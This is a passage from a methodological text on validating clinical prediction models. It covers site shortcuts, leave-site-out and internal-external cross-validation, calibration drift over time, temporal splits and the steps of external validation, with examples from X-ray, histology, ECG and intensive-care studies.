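The internal test predicted the Indiana result well when the rates were equal, but when they were unequal, the internal AUC rose while the Indiana AUC fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the internal figures alone show how much the network gained from the difference in rates.

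Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### Tissue slides and walking tests

Hospitals differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied tissue slides from many hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. For six types of cancer, a neural network identified which hospital had supplied each slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. Standardising the slides' colours lowered the average AUC somewhat, but it stayed above 0.85.

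The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 features of the tumours and patients, using two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. One used ordinary folds, which mixed slides from different hospitals, and the other used what they call preserved-site folds, which kept all slides from one hospital together. Assigning hospitals to folds at random could leave one fold with most of the cases, so they used an optimisation program to search for the assignment that made outcome rates as equal as possible across folds. The resulting folds matched the balance of the ordinary folds exactly for 32 of the 58 features.

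Keeping each hospital's patients in the same fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, though the changes ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable with ordinary folds, 20 no longer seemed predictable. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The mix of ancestries varies greatly between hospitals, so a network could predict ancestry from a hospital's staining. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, and networks trained with ordinary folds more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry.

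The AUC hardly changed for other predictions, including oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer, the distinction between lobular and ductal tumours, and tumour grade in kidney cancer. Pathologists already know that these features are visible in tissue. Preserved-site folds can thus help researchers decide which findings are worth testing at other hospitals. They are less reliable for rare mutations, where the AUC can change considerably by chance. They may also miss a real biological association that occurs at only one hospital.

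Models can learn site shortcuts even without images or neural networks. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression to detect Parkinson's disease from 159 measurements of how people walked across a pressure-sensitive mat. One site contributed 49 patients and no healthy controls, another contributed 49 controls and no patients, and a third, in Seattle, contributed 16 patients and 19 controls. The table gives the AUC for different inputs and tests.

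| Input | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Site only | Pooled, patient-wise nested cross-validation | 0.955 |
| Walking measurements | Pooled, patient-wise nested cross-validation | 0.882 |
| Walking measurements | Cross-validation within Seattle | 0.668 |
| Walking measurements | Trained at the other two sites, tested in Seattle | 0.576 |

The sites used the same models of equipment, the same software and the same protocol. It was still possible to tell a person's site from the measurements, even among people with the same diagnosis. This may be partly because the sites recruited different kinds of people. The average age was 78.9 for controls at the site without patients and 65.8 for patients at the site without controls.

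With only 35 people in Seattle, the 95% interval for the within-site AUC runs from 0.477 to 0.836. The walking measurements may therefore contain useful information about the disease, but the pooled AUC cannot show how much. Sifat and colleagues recommend tabulating outcomes by site before any modelling, and testing a model with site as its only predictor on the same folds as the clinical model. If the site-only model performs as well, the pooled AUC is poor evidence that the clinical predictors work.

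### When the relation differs

A model can fail at a new hospital even if nothing in its inputs identifies the hospital, because the outcome may be labelled differently there. In the X-ray study, the labels came from radiologists' reports, and the software that Zech and colleagues used for Mount Sinai recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This was a looser standard than at the other two institutions, so the same image could count as pneumonia in one dataset and not in another. Treatment can also change the relation between predictors and outcome, for example if one hospital gives high-risk patients a drug that another does not.

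Cross-validation within a single source helps distinguish this problem from the shortcut, because identifying the source cannot improve predictions when every patient comes from it. If performance still falls at another source, the relation may be different there, although a different mix of patients can also lower the AUC.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues made this comparison using data from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The trials recruited at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 patients had the necessary data at the start and after four weeks. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

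They used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment, to predict which patients would be in remission at four weeks. Their model was an elastic net, a regression with two penalty settings that limit the size and number of its coefficients. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Test data | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
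|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out folds of the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract says that the models had high accuracy within the trial where they were developed, but this refers to the 0.72 measured on the training patients. Most of that apparent accuracy had already disappeared in cross-validation, before any model was tested on a new trial.

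The 0.60 is probably too high. For each trial, the researchers tried 400 combinations of penalties in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, and reported the performance of the best combination on those same folds. Selecting and reporting on the same folds inflates the figure somewhat, so the loss caused by moving to another trial is probably smaller than the 0.06 difference between the two averages. Choosing the penalties by AUC rather than balanced accuracy may have limited this inflation.

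Balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off that separates predicted remission from predicted non-remission. Remission rates ranged from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial, so a cut-off that works well in one trial may work poorly in another, even if the model ranks patients equally well in both. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in predictions of the percentage change in symptoms, which need no cut-off. Random forests also failed to generalise.

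Chekroud and colleagues give three possible reasons for the poor results:

- **The patients differed too much between trials.** Schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But models did not reliably transfer even between the most similar trials. The three successful pairs all involved the adult trials, and this result did not hold consistently for other definitions of the outcome.
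- **The trials lacked the right data, or enough of it.** They had not recorded social circumstances, for example, which have helped to predict outcomes after a first psychotic episode. A larger number of patients might also have allowed more detailed models.
- **Outcomes depended on the context of each trial.** Recruitment, entry criteria and treatment protocols were constant within a trial, so a model trained on one trial could not learn their effects. The researchers note that large companies had run these trials in similar ways, and they expect ordinary clinics to differ more.

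A lack of useful data would also lower performance within a trial, which fits the weak cross-validation results. Differences in patients or context would explain the further fall between trials. The study's results cannot show how much each contributed. They also may not indicate how well models for easier tasks transfer, because this treatment outcome may be hard to predict anywhere.

### Holding out whole sites

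Leave-site-out cross-validation tests a model at sites that supplied none of its training data. A site can be a hospital, a region, a country or a trial.

1. The analyst counts the patients with and without the outcome at each site. A site with only one kind of patient cannot give an AUC.
2. The analyst sets one site aside and carries out every modelling step on the others, including imputation, selection of predictors and tuning.
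3. The resulting model predicts the outcomes at the site set aside, and the analyst measures discrimination and calibration there.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until each site has served once as the test site.
5. The analyst reports the result for each site and a summary, then fits the final model to the patients from all sites.

Medical statisticians usually call this internal-external cross-validation, particularly when they want to develop a final model from all the data and examine how its performance varies. The guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over developing a model at some centres and testing it once at the rest. A single split leaves fewer patients for development and reveals less about variation between centres.

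*Developing clinical prediction models*, another guide, describes models for people with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, whose developers left out one country at a time. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart failure study with many more clusters, covering 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England.

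Tuning a model's settings with random inner folds favours models that do well at sites in the training data. Leaving out one training site at a time in the inner loop favours models that do well at new sites. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) did this in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, where they predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in blood from four groups of patients. For each held-out group, they chose the penalty for one version of their logistic regression by leaving out each of the other three in turn.

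Internal-external cross-validation can also guide the choice of predictors. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, argue that the usual ways of building models ignore how the relationship between predictors and outcome differs between settings. They use the method during development to look for models that need less adjustment at new sites.

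### A test with electrocardiograms

Leave-site-out cross-validation should give a better estimate for new sites, but checking this requires data from another site that was not used in training or cross-validation. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) ran such a check in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from three Chinese sources, one American source and one mostly German source. The models had to detect 16 abnormalities and normal sinus rhythm.

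The researchers set one source aside and estimated performance from the other four, both by four-fold cross-validation with all four sources mixed and by leaving out one of the four at a time. They then trained a final model on all four sources and tested it on the fifth. The error of each estimate was the cross-validated AUC minus the AUC at the fifth source, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. They repeated this with each source as the test set and with four types of model.

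The table gives the errors for the macro-AUC, which is the average of the AUCs for the separate diagnoses. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the error varied between the five test sources.

| Model | Pooled folds, mean error (SD) | Leave-source-out, mean error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | 0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer neural network | 0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
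| Logistic regression | 0.047 (0.041) | 0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.068 (0.033) | 0.004 (0.026) |

Cross-validation with pooled folds overestimated the performance of all four models. Leave-source-out cross-validation removed nearly all of the average error, although the individual errors varied more for three of the models. Its root mean squared error, which combines the average error and its variation, was still lower for all four, falling from 0.076 to 0.026 for XGBoost but only from 0.159 to 0.137 for the residual network.

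Leinonen and colleagues also calculated an AUC over all diagnoses at once. A model can score higher on this measure by giving common diagnoses higher probabilities, but how common each diagnosis was varied greatly between sources. K-fold cross-validation on the pooled sources overestimated this AUC by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, while the average error of leave-source-out cross-validation was between −0.02 and 0.01.

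Five test sources are too few to establish that leave-source-out is unbiased. For the residual network, the SD of 0.137 gives the mean error a standard error of about 0.06, and this estimate is rough because the five experiments share most of their training data. The study is also less varied than it might appear, since about 70% of the ECGs came from China. Four of the sources lacked patient identifiers, so some people may have had ECGs in both the training and test data of the pooled folds. The published counts suggest that most people had only one ECG, so this overlap probably explains little of the optimism.

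The models could easily have relied on shortcuts, because the source of an ECG was easy to identify. A network using the recording, age and sex named the source correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always choosing the largest source. Diagnoses alone gave an accuracy of 62.5%, because the sources differed in which conditions they contained and how they labelled them.

Optimism also had causes other than shortcuts. In a separate experiment, Leinonen and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation within each source and tested the models on the other four. These models could not use differences between sources as shortcuts, but their cross-validated macro-AUC was still too high on average in 19 of the 20 combinations of source and model. The average error ranged from −0.008 to 0.134. It was smallest for models trained on the American source, and in some individual tests the AUC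 at the new source was higher than the cross-validated estimate.

### Few sites, uncertain results

Each model in leave-site-out cross-validation trains without one site, while the final model uses them all, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic, as it is in ordinary k-fold cross-validation. With three hospitals, each model learns from only two, and losing a third of the variety between hospitals may harm performance more than losing a random third of the patients. Reducing this bias requires data from more hospitals, not just more folds. Leinonen and colleagues argue that a pessimistic estimate is better than an optimistic one when a model is meant for new hospitals.

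Sites also tend to differ in size. The four groups in the sepsis study by Shukla and colleagues had 479, 371, 51 and 35 patients. Holding out the largest group removes more than half of the 936 patients from training. Holding out the smallest leaves 35 patients for testing, nine of whom died. If the model's true AUC were 0.75, the standard error of an AUC estimated from those 35 patients would be about 0.10.

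Even with large hospitals, a few sites cannot show precisely how much performance varies. Suppose that leave-site-out cross-validation at five equally large hospitals gives AUCs of 0.84, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.68. Their mean is 0.77 and their standard deviation is 0.06. If the AUCs of hospitals follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

0.77 ± 2.78 × 0.06 × √(1/5), or 0.70 to 0.84

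A hospital considering the model needs to know how it will do there, not how it does on average. The 95% prediction interval for one new hospital is

0.77 ± 2.78 × 0.06 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.59 to 0.95

The number 2.78 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five values. Reporting only the mean of 0.77 would hide both the hospital with 0.68 and the wider interval. The interval applies only to hospitals that resemble these five. Baygin and colleagues describe a scenario with three centres in which accuracy is 93.0% when the folds mix patients from all centres and 76.7% when each centre is held out in turn. They warn that the lower figure does not prove how accurate the model would be at a fourth centre.

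*Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* is an example of fuller reporting. Its researchers grouped Norwegian patients by the country's four health regions, with a fifth group for private hospitals. They held out each group in turn, measured performance on it, and combined the five results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true performance to differ between groups.

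Calibration can vary between hospitals even when discrimination is similar. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (Barreñada, Campo and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to draw a calibration curve for each centre and an overall curve with a prediction interval for new centres. The paper applies these methods to a model for ovarian tumours, using 2,489 patients from several centres. If the interval is wide, a predicted risk of 10% may correspond to quite different observed rates at different hospitals.

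### Predictions for known and new hospitals

A mixed-effects model gives each hospital a random intercept, as the model in the repeated-measurements example did for each patient. It can estimate the intercept of a hospital that took part in development, but for a new hospital it has to use the average intercept, which is zero.

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, divide the mean squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

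error = error from the estimated coefficients + τ² + σ²

Here τ² is the variance between hospitals that the predictors do not explain, and σ² is the variance between patients within a hospital. In the main version of the simulation, τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, so the error at a new hospital averages at least 5. With 20 earlier patients from a known hospital, the model can estimate that hospital's intercept well enough to reduce the variance of 4 to 1/(1/4 + 20) ≈ 0.05. The error there is about 1.05, excluding error in the coefficients. Pooled folds would measure the error at known hospitals, which is about one-fifth of the error at new ones.

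The simulations also show that adding hospitals reduces error at new hospitals more than adding patients from the same hospitals. With ten hospitals, increasing the total from 200 to 1,000 patients reduced the mixed model's error at new hospitals only from 5.47 to 5.45. With 1,000 patients from 50 hospitals, the error was 5.05. Ten hospitals give an imprecise estimate of the average level across all hospitals, however many patients each contributes.

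The mixed model still did slightly better at new hospitals than an ordinary regression that ignored which hospital patients came from. With 200 patients, ten hospitals and ten predictors, its error was 5.46, compared with 5.66 for the ordinary regression. It estimates the coefficients more precisely because it accounts for the resemblance between patients from the same hospital. The advantage was larger with many predictors or few patients, reaching nearly 17% with 50 predictors.

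Zhang and colleagues then predicted the logarithm of the length of stay in intensive care, using a database of 206 American hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by how far their average stay was from the overall average, tested on the 20 furthest from it, and trained on the next ten. At the new hospitals, the mixed model reduced the mean squared error by 5.0%, from 0.560 to 0.532. In ten-fold cross-validation within the training hospitals, where the model could use each hospital's intercept, it reduced the error by 10.1%, from 0.223 to 0.201.

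The researchers present this as a stress test, and the gap between 0.201 and 0.532 is larger than would be usual when a model moves to a new hospital. Differences between hospitals accounted for 57% of the variance among the test hospitals but only about 3% in the whole database. At a typical hospital, the choice between pooled and leave-site-out folds would probably matter much less for this outcome. The mixed model did better at the new hospitals in all ten folds, but each fold used the same 20 hospitals, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate tests.

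For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a mixed model discriminated better than ordinary logistic regression only if its predictions included the estimated effects of known clusters. In new clusters, the two models did about equally well. An analyst who compared them using pooled folds could therefore choose the mixed model for an advantage it would not have at a new hospital.

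### When pooled folds are right

If several hospitals develop a model for their own future patients, pooled folds are the right choice, as Leinonen and colleagues recommend. But each site's outcome rate in the study must match its rate in practice. In the Parkinson's study, the rates depended on whom the researchers recruited at each site. One site supplied only patients, but its future visitors could well be healthy, so the pooled AUC would be too high even for use at the same three sites.

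A pooled AUC can also mislead when the rates are genuine, because it compares patients from different hospitals. Doctors usually need to distinguish between patients at their own hospital. The X-ray network with a pooled AUC of 0.931 had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Even with pooled folds, the analyst can calculate the AUC separately for each hospital's held-out patients, so that telling hospitals apart no longer raises it.

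Developers who expect to use a model both at their own hospitals and elsewhere can estimate its performance in both settings. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes an analysis of 30-day mortality at five hospitals. In each round, the researchers set one hospital aside and randomly split the patients from the other four, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They used the 20% to estimate performance at the development hospitals, and the hospital set aside to estimate performance at a new one.

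## Change over time and temporal validation

A hospital that helps develop a model will use it on patients who arrive after the study ends. By then its patients, treatments and record software may have changed. Researchers call such changes drift. Random folds hide drift because they mix patients from all years, so the model is partly trained on patients who arrived later than those it is tested on, which never happens in real use. If a study has equal numbers of patients in each of ten years, about 90% of the training patients for a held-out patient from the first year arrived in a later year. Averaged over all held-out patients, the share is about 45%.

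Random folds also hide changes in how often the outcome occurs. If the rate falls steadily from 10% to 5% over the ten years, it is about 7.5% in every fold. A model trained on nine folds predicts an average risk of about 7.5%, which matches the rate in the tenth. But unless its predictors reflect the decline, its average prediction for patients in the final year is already about 1.5 times the actual rate.

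Temporal validation trains a model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. Machine-learning researchers seldom do this. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had taken time into account. One reason is that public databases often hide the dates. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) explains that MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by a random amount, which preserves the order of events within a patient but scrambles the order between patients. The paper rebuilds an approximate order from the presumed real year of admission. That order may be unreliable because, according to Zhou and colleagues, the database gives only a three-year range rather than an exact year.

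### What each kind of change damages

When an outcome becomes half as common, a model's AUC can stay the same while its predicted risks become about twice as high as they should be. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 patients into three risk groups, and 1,000 of them (10%) have the outcome. The predicted risk in each group equals the observed rate. Some years later, 500 of 10,000 patients (5%) have the outcome. Patients with the outcome are spread over the three groups in the same proportions as before, and so are patients without it.

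| Risk group | Predicted risk | Outcomes at first | Outcomes later | Observed risk later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8% | 100 of 5,500 | 50 of 5,750 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 10% | 300 of 3,000 | 150 of 3,000 | 5% |
| High | 40% | 600 of 1,500 | 300 of 1,250 | 24% |

The AUC is 0.825 in both periods because it depends only on those two sets of proportions. The predicted risks now average about 9%, but the observed rate is 5%. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, they will still treat all 3,000 patients in the medium group, whose actual risk has halved.

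In this simple case, a correction that *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) gives for adjusting predicted risks restores calibration:

logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) + logit(0.05) − logit(0.10)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula changes 40% to 24% and 10% to 5%. It lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC do not change. But the analyst has to know the new frequency and cannot get it from folds drawn from the old data.

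A change in the mix of patients affects the AUC more directly. If a clinic begins to see mostly people in the middle of the risk range, their predicted risks lie closer together and the model ranks them less accurately. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason discrimination tends to be lower in more uniform populations. The AUC can fall this way even if every predicted risk is still correct. Calibration also gets worse if the model was wrong about a kind of patient who has become more common.

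New treatments change the relation between predictors and outcome. A treatment that lowers everyone's odds by a similar factor mainly harms calibration, much as in the example. One that mostly helps high-risk patients makes their outcomes more like everyone else's, which harms both calibration and the AUC. Using the model can also have this effect if doctors act on its warnings and prevent some of the outcomes it predicted.

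Changes in coding or record software can suddenly remove a predictor or alter its meaning, and can severely worsen both calibration and the AUC. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that missing inputs and data delays were more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in patients or outcome frequency. Calibration also deteriorated earlier and further than the AUC.

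### Kidney injury and heart surgery

An early study of calibration drift, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of the risk of kidney injury in hospital. It then tested each model on admissions from the following nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but they overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

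The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the end, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overestimate the rate by about 24%. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimate mainly to this decline, and they linked the differences between types of model to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. Patients also became older and more often had diabetes or a history of cancer. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern of stable discrimination and worsening calibration for deaths within 30 days of admission. In that study, random forests, neural networks and one form of penalised logistic regression were less sensitive to changes in the make-up of the patient group (case mix).

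EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk over time. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the period, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the predictions went from 1.4 to 2.7 times the observed rate. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risk, while better care may have lowered their actual risk. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

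### A change of record software

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured a much more sudden change. They obtained the real year of care for 21,877 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of each stay. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, which changed the codes for its measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

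For each test year, the researchers retrained four types of model on data from all earlier years, then tested them on that year. One version of the models used 181 laboratory values and vital signs under their original codes. For another, the researchers used clinical knowledge to group codes for the same quantity, giving 68 categories. The table gives the average AUC over the test years and the largest fall in AUC from the first test year.

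| Model | Original codes, average AUC | Largest fall | Grouped codes, average AUC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With random folds, which put records from both systems in the training data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the original codes and 0.86 on the grouped codes. These estimates overstated its average AUC in later years by 0.054 and 0.017, respectively. The yearly models were trained on fewer patients in the early years, but this probably explains little of the gap, because performance with grouped codes hardly improved as the training data grew tenfold. Retraining did not quickly restore performance. Of the models that used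 the original codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system.

Zhou and colleagues compared random and time-ordered evaluation on six data sources. Random splits mostly gave a higher AUC than any model a hospital could have been using at the time. In American lung cancer registry data, the AUC rose sharply in 1988, when the registries introduced new codes for the extent of the disease. Many models lost accuracy when those codes disappeared in 2003. Performance was fairly stable in the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data, although the three-year date ranges in the intensive care and X-ray data may have smoothed out some changes.

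The type of split also affected which model looked best. On random splits, a neural network had the highest AUC, or tied for it, for breast, colon and lung cancer. Logistic regression had a higher AUC once the training data were 30, 5 and 4 years old, respectively.

### Recent comparisons

Two recent studies tested models both internally and on later patients, but neither had enough later patients to measure drift precisely. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* reports an AUC of 0.826 on a random test set and 0.819 on later patients, with similar calibration. But the later group had only 172 people, about 36 of whom had the outcome. The 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.768 to 0.870, so the study could easily have missed a drop of several hundredths.

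Having few cases in the later data can also exaggerate a drop in performance. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transition to Functional Upper Limb Recovery*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, a random forest predicted two outcomes about as well in later patients as in cross-validation. For a third, its AUC was 0.102 lower, but only five of the later patients had that outcome. Moving one of those five from the top of the ranking by predicted probability to the middle would lower the AUC by 0.10.

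Some models continue to perform well even when practice changes a great deal. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture tool from October 2021 to September 2022, while COVID-19 rules and treatments were changing almost monthly. The AUC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests, although the training data included no patients with COVID-19. Schuessler, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally*, found moderate drift in a study of emergency visits and hospital stays among more than 24,000 cancer patients. The overestimate from random folds depends on what changed during the study, so an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

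### Splitting by date

The simplest design uses a single cut-off date, T.

1. The analyst chooses T so that enough patients have the outcome after it.
2. The analyst trains the model on patients whose outcome window ended by T. Imputation, selection of predictors and tuning use only these patients.
3. The model predicts the outcomes of patients who reach the moment of prediction after T.
4. The analyst measures the AUC and calibration for the later period as a whole and for each year or quarter within it.
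5. The analyst refits the model on all the data before a hospital uses it.

A rolling-origin evaluation repeats this with several cut-off dates, to imitate a hospital that retrains its model regularly.

1. The analyst finds the earliest date by which a hospital would have had enough data to train a model.
2. The analyst trains a model on the data available at that date, using either the full history or only the last few years.
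3. The analyst tests the model on the next period, such as the following year.
4. The analyst moves the date forward by the planned interval between retrainings and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.
5. The analyst reports the result for each period as well as the average.

If the hospital does not plan to retrain, the analyst can test each model on all later periods to see how its performance changes over time, as Zhou and colleagues did. This takes more computing because the number of models grows with the number of dates. Zhou and colleagues also compared training on the full history with training on the last four periods. Models trained on the full history were generally more reliable as they aged. In national COVID-19 data, where conditions changed quickly and there were many patients, training on the last four months gave better results.

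Developers can also use temporal validation to choose a model. *A Machine Learning System for Retaining Patients in HIV Care* (2020) describes a system that predicts, on the first of each month, which patients will drop out of care in the next 12 months. Its developers wanted steady performance, so they chose the model whose precision was most often within 0.05 of the best model's in each of the last five periods. As with ordinary tuning, a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance then requires data not used to choose it, here from a later period.

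### The gap between training and testing

Step 2 of the single cut-off design requires a gap. If t₀ is the moment of prediction and w is the length of the outcome window, a patient can be in the training data only if

t₀ + w ≤ T

Suppose a model predicts death within 12 months and the cut-off date T is 1 January 2024. The training data can then include only patients with a prediction date of 1 January 2023 or earlier. For a patient admitted in December 2023, the label depends on what happened up to December 2024, which nobody knew on the cut-off date. Including that patient would let the model learn from the test period. If an epidemic raised mortality in the spring of 2024, for instance, the training labels would reflect it.

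The gap has to be longer than w if outcomes take time to reach the record. It also has to apply to every patient. If an analyst kept the patients from 2023 who had died by the cut-off date and left out only the others whose year of follow-up was not yet over, the training data would contain too many deaths and the model would overestimate risk.

The gap between training and test data excludes only a month of data for deaths within 30 days, but five years for five-year survival, so even the newest model a hospital can train for that outcome is based on patients from at least five years earlier. Zhou and colleagues define their training data as running up to the cut-off date and their test data as starting in the next period, with no gap. Their cancer models predict five-year survival, so a model dated 2000 would have needed outcomes recorded as late as 2005. Some of the cancer results may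 therefore be too favourable to the time-ordered models.

### Patients on both sides of the cut

A patient may have admissions both before and after the cut-off date. Assigning all of a patient's records to the period of the first admission does not separate the periods, because the training data would then include the 2024 admission of someone first admitted in 2021.

If the model will serve everyone who comes to the hospital, returning patients can stay in both the training and test sets, because the model used in practice will also have trained on their earlier admissions. The analyst should still report results separately for new and returning patients, since information learned from a patient's earlier admissions may help only when that patient returns.

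To support a claim about new patients, the analyst tests only on people whose first admission came after the cutoff date T. This excludes patients who were also admitted before T, who are often sicker, so the result does not describe all of the hospital's later patients. Keeping them in the test set and removing their earlier admissions from the training data would bias a mortality model. These patients all survived their earlier admissions, so the training data would lose survivors and the model would overestimate the risk of death.

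When a patient's data consist of overlapping time windows, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends splitting the data by patient before creating the windows. Splitting by patient or by time does not fix the problem of predictors recorded after the prediction is needed, because they are just as misleading in data from a later year.

### One later period at one hospital

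Validation with a single cut-off date tests a model on only one future period, and the result can depend on the date chosen. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) shows this with models that predict clicks on advertisements. At one cut-off date, random splits overstated the AUC of all three models by about 0.014. At another, the differences were no larger than 0.001 in either direction. Medical researchers who tested only at a date like the second would have concluded that drift was not a concern.

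The usual confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, because it reflects only the chance variation in which patients arrived during the chosen period. Trying several dates gives some idea of it. The perioperative model, for instance, was trained on data from 2010 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2021, and its developers then checked cut-offs from 2016 to 2019. Results from neighbouring dates share most of their data, so four cut-offs provide much less evidence than four independent tests. No past period can represent a change that has not happened yet, such as the next replacement of the record software.

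Temporal validation also keeps the most recent patients out of the training data, which can make the model less accurate. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a mortality model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on Hong Kong patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with training data from 2008, 0.881 with data from 2013 and 0.878 with data from 2017. The AUC was less than 0.03 lower with the 2008 data than with the 2017 data, but after a change like the one in Boston, the most recent data may be the only data in the current format. Refitting the model on all the data includes those patients, but the refitted model has not been tested on later ones.

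A time-ordered split can also give a worse performance estimate than a random one simply because it leaves fewer patients for training. To measure drift alone, an analyst should use the same number of training patients in both splits.

Researchers disagree about what to call a test on later patients from the same hospital. Van Calster and colleagues count it as external validation, while *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* places it between internal and external. The later patients usually pass through the same scanners, laboratories and coding departments as the earlier ones. A model that relies on marks specific to the hospital can therefore keep doing so for years, and its AUC on later patients will stay high. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, regard later but otherwise similar cohorts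 as little evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. If a study has several hospitals and enough years of data, the analyst can test the model across both time and hospitals by training on the early patients of some hospitals and testing on the later patients of another.

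## What external validation shows and what it cannot show

Cross-validation and splits by date leave the final, refitted model untested. External validation tests this model on patients from a source that its developers did not use. It can reveal faults that do not appear in any split of the development data, such as a predictor that other hospitals measure differently. But the result describes one group of patients in one period. If the AUC is lower than in cross-validation, the cross-validation may have been biased, but the drop has several other possible causes.

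### The steps of an external validation

The outline below follows Riley, Archer and colleagues' 2024 guide, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, but adds a sample-size calculation as step 3.

1. The researchers obtain the model exactly as its developers specified it, as an equation or as software, and leave it unchanged. Refitting it to the new data would create a different model.
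2. They define the patients, setting, moment of prediction and outcome for which hospitals would use the model, and find or collect data that match.
3. They calculate how many patients they need.
4. They run the model on every patient and store the predicted risks.
5. They measure discrimination and calibration, both overall and in important subgroups.
6. If the model is meant to guide treatment, they measure its clinical usefulness at risk thresholds chosen beforehand with clinicians and patients.

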